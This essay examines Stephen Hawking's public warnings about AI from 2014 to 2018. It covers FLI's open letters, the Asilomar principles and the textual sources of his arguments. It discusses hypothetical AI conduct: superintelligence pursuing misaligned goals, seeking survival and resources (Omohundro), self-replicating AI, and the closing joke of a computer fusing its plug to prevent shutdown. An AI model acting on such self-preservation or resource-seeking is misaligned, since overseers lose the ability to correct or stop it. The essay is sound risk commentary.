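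An angrier article in Popular Science accused the reporters of lying. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise nearer-term concerns, such as systems that reach their goals by means nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that the coverage was almost all about superintelligence.

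Tegmark says FLI's favourite among the hundreds of articles was one that mocked the rest. The line he quotes, about "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot", comes from the Popular Science piece. He leaves out its description of Musk and Hawking, both members of FLI's board, as "the collective voice of AI panic".

The headlines were wrong about the letter, but they were closer to the truth about Hawking, who had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could end the human race, and partly right about FLI. When Musk's donation became public, Popular Science added an update because Musk had said in the announcement that one could construct scenarios from which human civilisation does not recover. The magazine admitted that it had underplayed how much FLI cared about superintelligence. FLI had kept the letter mild so that sceptics would sign it, which made it a poor guide to what worried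 FLI's founders.

### A ban on weapons, and 23 principles

The second letter was blunter, as GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) noted. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones don't count, because a person chooses their targets.

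The signatories argue that AI weapons are feasible within years and will spread easily because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare or costly materials. They say that if one major military power pushes ahead, others will follow, the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists and dictators will eventually buy them on the black market. None of this requires a machine smarter than people. The signatories also worry that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash against the whole field. In January, Russell and colleagues had only asked whether a ban was practicable, but in July he and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, were in Buenos Aires to announce a letter demanding one.

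The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures on the open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, in a copy distributed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and listed Hawking among the notable signatories. Only 2,981 of the signatories, about 15%, were AI or robotics researchers. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also named Hawking, identifying him as a CSER adviser. The ban has not been adopted. FLI reported that in September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum it co-sponsored were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

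The third text, the Asilomar AI Principles, came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Lucas Perry of FLI read the many reports on AI that governments, universities and companies had published, and the team condensed their recommendations into a list. The participants revised the list in small groups and then voted, and FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them accepted. FLI's 2018 annual report, *Making a Difference*, lists "the late Stephen Hawking" among the signatories.

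Unlike the two letters, the principles mention superintelligence outright. Under them, people should develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and AI that can improve itself must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Other principles cover goal alignment, privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound about as controversial as "peace, love and motherhood". He thinks others are more substantive, and suggests testing them by stating the opposite. Someone who calls research on existential risk a total waste, for example, would violate principle 21. But that principle requires only planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects no impact can sign it and do nothing. Even Yann LeCun, a sceptic at Facebook, agreed to the principles. The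 press again gave the credit to the famous outsiders. Grebey's article for the website Inverse, for example, was titled *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*.

### How FLI itself used the name

FLI was more restrained with Hawking's name than the newspapers were. Hawking comes 46th on its list of prominent signatories for the January letter. The list starts with 35 people who nearly all work in AI, followed by Tallinn, Musk and a few other entrepreneurs and professors. Tegmark (2015) announced the July letter in *Open letter on AI weapons*, where he boasted of 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations but did not mention Hawking.

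Hawking's seat on the board was more useful to FLI than his signatures. In May 2015, he spoke about AI at a Google conference outside London. Tegmark (2015) recommended the talk on FLI's website in *Hawking AI speech*, introducing Hawking as a man "who serves on our FLI Scientific Advisory Board". A Scientific American column that year, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, quoted Hawking's warning, interviewed Tegmark at length and also noted that Hawking was an adviser to Tegmark's institute.

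Hawking also endorsed *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's 2017 book. The Institute of Art and Ideas' *Max Tegmark* page quotes a shortened version, which says "all of us" should ask how to raise the odds of "reaping the benefits of future AI and avoiding the risks". In full, that sentence differs from the last sentence of the op-ed only in the words "of future AI". Hawking adds that the book "will help you join it", which echoes the end of Tegmark's first chapter, where he calls the discussion about AI the most important of our time and asks readers to "please join it!" Perhaps Hawking reused a sentence he liked, or perhaps somebody drafted the endorsement for him, as often happens with book blurbs. Either way, the endorsement repeated Tegmark's own phrases under Hawking's name, since Tegmark probably helped write the op-ed.

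Hawking died on 14 March 2018. Tegmark's memorial post for the Future of Life Institute praises him for having "tirelessly helped us highlight the importance of long-term thinking", and for not being afraid to sound the alarm about technology "from nuclear weapons to AI". Tegmark thus describes Hawking's contribution as publicity. The institute's 2018 annual report reprints the post on a page of its own. In the report's opening message, Tegmark tells supporters that the best way to honour Hawking is to follow his advice that creativity, willpower and a positive attitude can overcome seemingly insurmountable challenges. This is a fairly gentle use of Hawking's name, since it attributes no new opinion to him. The institute's profile of Hawking, written after his death, does not mention AI.

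### A physicist's authority

Popular Science argued that AI was neither Hawking's subject nor Musk's, and that their remarks had "the ring of truth" only because both men were brilliant at something else. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that one-sided coverage of the supposed dangers was impugning his field.

The Scientific American column is a good example of what they objected to. It was one thing for an easily spooked public to mistrust AI, the columnist wrote, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" The column gives Hawking's conclusion but none of his reasons. It also claims that all three men were responding to an initiative of Tegmark's, which is wrong about Hawking, who had warned in 2001 that computers might take over.

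Tegmark answers that the experts signed too. He writes that once the letter was out, anyone who claimed that the worriers did not understand AI was implying that "a who's who of leading AI researchers" did not understand it either. The signatories did include leading researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Hassabis, LeCun and Etzioni himself.

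This shows that people inside the field also wanted safety research, but it doesn't support Hawking's own warning, because the researchers had signed a much weaker statement. Etzioni could sign it and still think the alarm was overblown. Selman, who helped to produce it, told Popular Science that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". But someone who saw Hawking's name in the headline and the researchers' names under the letter could easily conclude that they all shared his fear. FLI complained about this confusion and probably also benefited from it.

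The researchers' doubts also deserve some scepticism. In the same interview, Selman said it was much less clear whether computers would ever be great programmers or great mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. Less than twelve years later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At the Puerto Rico conference, the median guess for human-level AI was 2055, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Knowing how to build the AI of 2015 evidently didn't help much in predicting the AI of 2026, so Hawking's lack of expertise is a weak reason to dismiss his warning. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and most of them came from Good, Tegmark and Russell anyway.

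### What FLI has asked for since

FLI's demands have become much stronger since Hawking's death. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter has 31,810 signatures. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. That statement has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter.

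FLI lost part of its coalition because its demands grew stronger. The founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 letter, and leaders of AI companies agreed to the Asilomar Principles. Bengio and Russell supported the pause letter, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the only AI company leader who did was Musk. His worry of December 2014, that research alone would let reckless developers forge ahead, had in effect become FLI's policy.

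Neither demand mentions Hawking, and he signed nothing so strong. The only ban he supported for FLI was on one class of weapons. The closest he came to the 2025 statement was endorsing the Asilomar principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, which restricts building it but does not forbid it. A supporter of the prohibition could argue that nobody can meet that condition yet, so a ban follows. LeCun agreed to the same principle without believing that a ban follows, and Hawking's signature is compatible with either view.

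## Hawking's own statements from the 2014 BBC interview to his last book

Hawking gave his starkest warning about AI in a BBC television interview on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had just built him a new system. Its software, developed partly by the British company SwiftKey, used a basic form of AI to learn how he thought and suggest words he might want next. When the interviewer asked about the technology, Hawking said that primitive AI had already proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

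The talk of extinction was new. But Hawking had already contrasted fast computers with slow genes in 2001, and the idea of machines that redesign themselves came from Good and had appeared in the op-ed. A reply in The Conversation quoted an even closer precedent, a 1967 warning by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that researchers might go from no serious experience of machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine in "a month or so".

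Hawking's reasoning has a gap, because a species can be superseded without dying out. Humans overtook chimpanzees long ago, but chimpanzees still exist. His argument also needed a reason why the machines would harm people, which he did not give until the following year.

The BBC got a less gloomy view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time". He also said, in a remark Hawking later used, that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than us would help us infinitely, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

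### Bishop's objection

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, replied in New Scientist with *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014). He thought Hawking was wrong because computers will never match all human mental faculties, but also right, because even limited machines might threaten humanity's future. He gave three arguments for the limit, and expanded on them in a later chapter, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*:

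1. Computers don't understand anything. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man follows a program's rules for manipulating Chinese characters. He holds a perfect conversation without understanding a word of it, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.
2. Computers aren't conscious. Over any short period a rock passes through a series of physical states, and one can pair these off with the states of a program as it runs. If running the program produced conscious experience, the rock would be conscious too, which Bishop finds absurd.
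3. Computers lack mathematical insight. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they can't be working like a computer.

The arguments about understanding and consciousness don't address Hawking's claim, even if they are sound. Searle assumes that the program converses perfectly, and a machine that behaves perfectly without understanding anything could still redesign itself or win a war. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person chased by a heat-seeking missile, who would still worry even if they believed that machines can't have goals.

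Only the argument from mathematics sets a limit on what computers can do, and it has a well-known weakness. A mathematician can be sure that a system's Gödel statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind. Bishop concedes that critics have attacked such arguments at length. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't strictly refute Penrose, because a proof that a computer can check lies inside a formal system and his argument is about truths outside it. But computers can evidently do mathematics of the highest order without whatever Penrose thinks they lack.

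Bishop is much more convincing about the dangers of stupid machines. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. He fears that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way. He also uses an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise her fear, but a machine may detect one person charging and two with weapons.

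Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, also saw the danger in machines that are too dumb, but thought they endanger individuals rather than humanity. Neither man's point counts against Hawking, because the danger from dumb machines doesn't rule out a danger from later, more intelligent ones.

### The Google speech, May 2015

Hawking soon made a point very similar to Bishop's. In a speech at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London, he recalled the 2010 stock market "flash crash" that computerised trading set off, and asked what such a crash would look like in defence. CSER lists the video as *Theoretical Physicist* (2015) under 12 May 2015, the day before Tegmark recommended it on FLI's website. The blog post *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021) gives the full text, taken from subtitles, and Tech Monitor's quotation from the speech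 matches it closely.

In the speech, Hawking argued that machines can equal people. He thought there was no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a computer, and that evolution implied none between an earthworm's brain and a human one. Computers could therefore match or exceed human intelligence in principle. This argument is weaker than it looks, because many small steps can add up to a difference in kind, as in the evolution from bacteria to humans. Hawking also used the op-ed's simpler and stronger argument that no physical law prevents machines from reaching human intelligence.

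He went on to predict that computers would probably overtake humans within 100 years, and that people would then have to make sure the machines "have goals aligned with ours". He had not mentioned goals to the BBC. In this later account, the outcome depends on what the machines are trying to do as well as on how fast they improve.

Most of the rest repeats the op-ed, from the self-driving cars to the aliens. In the speech, the aliens send a "text message", and ignoring AI could be our "worst mistake ever". Both phrases appear in the version on Tegmark's blog, but The Independent had changed them, so whoever prepared the speech probably worked from Tegmark's copy. The ending also resembles Tegmark's January 2015 essay for Edge, in which he observed that people learned to make fire and then developed fire extinguishers, and that nuclear energy, synthetic biology and AI call for more care. Hawking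 used the fire extinguisher example and almost the same list, and concluded that with such technologies we should "get things right the first time".

Other parts sound like Hawking alone. He remarked that much human behaviour had been "pretty stupid", again compared Moore's law with genetic engineering, and drew a moral for human endeavour from his theory that the universe has no boundary. He called cheap AI weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" two months before the phrase appeared in FLI's letter on autonomous weapons, though either Hawking or FLI could have got it from the other.

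### Competence, not malice

Hawking gave his fullest account of the danger in his answers to Reddit users. The archived copy, *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), shows that the moderators collected questions on 27 July 2015 and had added his written replies by 8 October. Four days later, Tegmark (2015) reprinted the six exchanges about AI on FLI's website in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

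A teacher of AI complained that students kept bringing up the Terminator, and asked how Hawking would describe his own beliefs to them. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He compared this to someone who runs a hydroelectric project and finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. The reasoning goes like this:

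1. The engineer has a goal, clean electricity, and there is nothing wrong with it.
2. The best plan for reaching the goal involves flooding the anthill.
3. The goal gives the ants no weight, so the engineer has no reason to choose a plan that is even slightly worse.
4. The ants are far less capable than the engineer and can't prevent the flood.
5. The ants drown, although nobody wished them any harm.

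In this analogy, the engineer is a superintelligent AI and the ants are people. The argument does not depend on the machine being evil or conscious.

The third step matters most. Suppose sparing the anthill would cost one dollar. An engineer who values it at two dollars will pay, and one who values it at nothing won't. More intelligence would make the second engineer better at building dams but give him no new reason to care about ants. The example also offers some hope, which Hawking didn't mention. If sparing people takes few resources, an AI that cares about them only a little will still spare them.

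Unlike the ants, who did not design the engineers, people design AI, and Hawking doesn't explain why they would give it goals that leave people out. The usual answer is that it's hard to state everything one wants. In an example on FLI's website, a passenger tells an intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

The comparison also doesn't show that an AI's plans would conflict with people's interests. Most anthills are nowhere near a dam, and ants do well on a planet that humans dominate. Hawking addressed this when he replied to a biologist, who had objected that species compete because of billions of years of selection, whereas an AI has no such history and may have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that people shouldn't expect an AI to have the goals of an evolved creature. But he cited the computer scientist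 Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both make success more likely. People might then lose resources they need.

Hawking's Reddit argument is much better than the one he gave the BBC, in which humans lost an evolutionary contest, the picture the biologist objected to. On Reddit, he argued that almost any goal leads to harm if the AI pursues it without limit. That condition is the weak point, because an AI with a modest goal gains very little from a second power station, and it is disputed whether real systems will pursue anything so single-mindedly.

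Hawking was also more careful about timing in his Reddit answers than in the Google speech. He told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. He still wanted research to start at once, since it might take decades. He drew the line for safe machine intelligence at the point where an AI is better than people at designing AI. Beyond that point, machines might end up further above us in intelligence than we are above snails.

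### Whose ants?

Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* has the same sentence about the anthill, except that Tegmark writes "ant hater" where Hawking had "evil ant-hater". Hawking's version came out almost two years earlier, so he can't have taken it from the book.

However, Tegmark used the example before Hawking did. His Edge essay includes the ants, the hydroelectric dam and the phrase "too bad for the ants". Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) recommended the collection containing that essay on 21 January, more than eight months before Hawking's answers appeared. Tegmark also told the story in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an interview for Scientific American's October 2015 issue, where the dam brings "green energy" and the engineer is not "an evil ant-killer". He must have given the interview before the issue went to press, so probably before Hawking's answers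 came out.

Hawking therefore almost certainly got the anthill example from Tegmark, directly or indirectly, but it is unclear who wrote the finished sentence. Tegmark may have drafted it for him, or Hawking may have polished his friend's example and Tegmark may then have used the result in his book. FLI's *Benefits & Risks* also has the sentence, but that page is undated and mentions a conference from 2017, so it doesn't settle the question. The public credited Hawking, the more famous of the two. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) opens with the ants and calls them the analogy that "the superstar physicist Stephen Hawking used".

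### Who owns the machines

Another Reddit user asked about mass unemployment. Hawking replied that if machines made everything, the outcome would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure if the machines' owners shared it, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

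The first part is hard to dispute. Most people get their income by selling their work, and if nobody needs that work, they depend on owning machines or on a share of what the owners make. They also lose the power to strike. His claim about the trend, for which he gave no figures, is more debatable. Inequality had grown in the United States and several other rich countries since about 1980, but economists disagree about how much of that was due to technology rather than trade, weaker unions and lower taxes on the rich.

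This danger doesn't require superintelligence or a misaligned machine, since an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could make matters worse. This reveals an ambiguity in Hawking's answer about ants, where he wanted AI to have goals aligned with "ours" but didn't say whose goals those were.

The point about lobbying is probably Hawking's own. It is not in the op-ed or Tegmark's Edge essay, and he returned to the subject in a December 2016 Guardian article, where he predicted that AI would extend job losses from factories deep into the middle classes.

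### From Cambridge to Lisbon, 2016–2017

On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million centre that Cambridge runs with Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. The University of Cambridge published the transcript in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He hoped AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. He also warned of "new ways for the few to oppress the many", which gave his worry about inequality a political form. He recalled that "I and a few others" had called in 2014 for more research, and was glad that "someone was listening to me!"

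Hawking then told his Cambridge audience that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. This was a step backwards from his explanation a year earlier that an AI could do great harm while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. A listener could easily have concluded that the danger was a machine that rebels.

In March 2017 Hawking told The Times that humanity needed to identify threats from technology, including nuclear war, biological war and AI, sooner and act before they got out of control. He said this might require some form of world government, which would at least deal with rivals who refuse to hold back on AI. But he immediately added that a world government might become a tyranny, and he did not suggest how to prevent that. A tyranny with powerful AI would give the few the most complete means imaginable of oppressing the many.

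That autumn he told Wired that he feared AI might replace humans altogether. People write computer viruses, he reasoned, so someone will design an AI that improves and copies itself, and this would be a new form of life that outperforms humans. The warning resembles the one he gave the BBC, but the argument is different and rather better, because it depends on only one reckless or malicious designer, and because natural selection applies to programs once they copy themselves with variations. That second point partly answers the biologist on Reddit. Hawking had already been saying since 1994 that computer viruses should count as life.

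A week later, on Monday 6 November 2017, Hawking addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) quotes him as saying that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know." He added that we can't know whether AI will help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us. Computerworld made a headline out of those words, but Hawking, or whoever helped with his speeches, had adopted them almost exactly from Carpenter, whom the BBC chose to balance him in its 2014 report.

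Hawking always presented AI as a source of both great benefit and great danger. He began even the BBC interview by giving thanks for a useful machine. In Lisbon he again called himself an optimist and praised European lawmakers working on rules for AI and robots.

### The last book

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. He was working on it when he died, and his colleagues and family finished it from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. Most of its chapter on whether AI will outsmart us is familiar from the earlier texts.

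It is easy to see where the earlier texts were joined. Hawking's conclusion from the earthworm, taken from the Google speech, leads straight into the Reddit answer about Einstein being smarter than his parents. The speech's forecast of 100 years follows, with the doubling time for computer power changed from two years to 18 months. The text then moves to the snails from Reddit, the need for aligned goals from the speech, and the op-ed's warning against dismissing all this as science fiction.

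| Passage in the last book | Earliest dated source | Hawking's use in between |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term impact depends on who controls AI, long-term impact on whether anyone can | 2014 op-ed | Google speech |
| The aliens' message | 2014 op-ed | Google speech |
| Fire and the fire extinguisher | Tegmark, January 2015 | Google speech |
| The anthill and the hydroelectric project | Tegmark, January 2015 | Reddit answers |
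| Machines as far above us as we are above snails | Hawking, October 2015 | None |

Hawking's last book was published after his death and understandably reuses his speeches, but this hides how his thinking had moved from extinction in 2014 to goals and inequality in 2015 and to government in 2017. For example, the book repeats a line from the Google speech that automation may bring "great prosperity and equality". Five months after that speech, Hawking said on Reddit that technology was increasing inequality.

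The chapter has some newer material on governance. Hawking describes a report to the European Parliament that considered a form of legal personhood for the most advanced AI and called for designers to build a kill switch into every robot. He seems to have had little faith in the switch. He answers the question of why people couldn't simply pull the plug with an old joke, which the science-fiction writer Fredric Brown had told in 1954. People ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies, "There is now," and fuses the plug.
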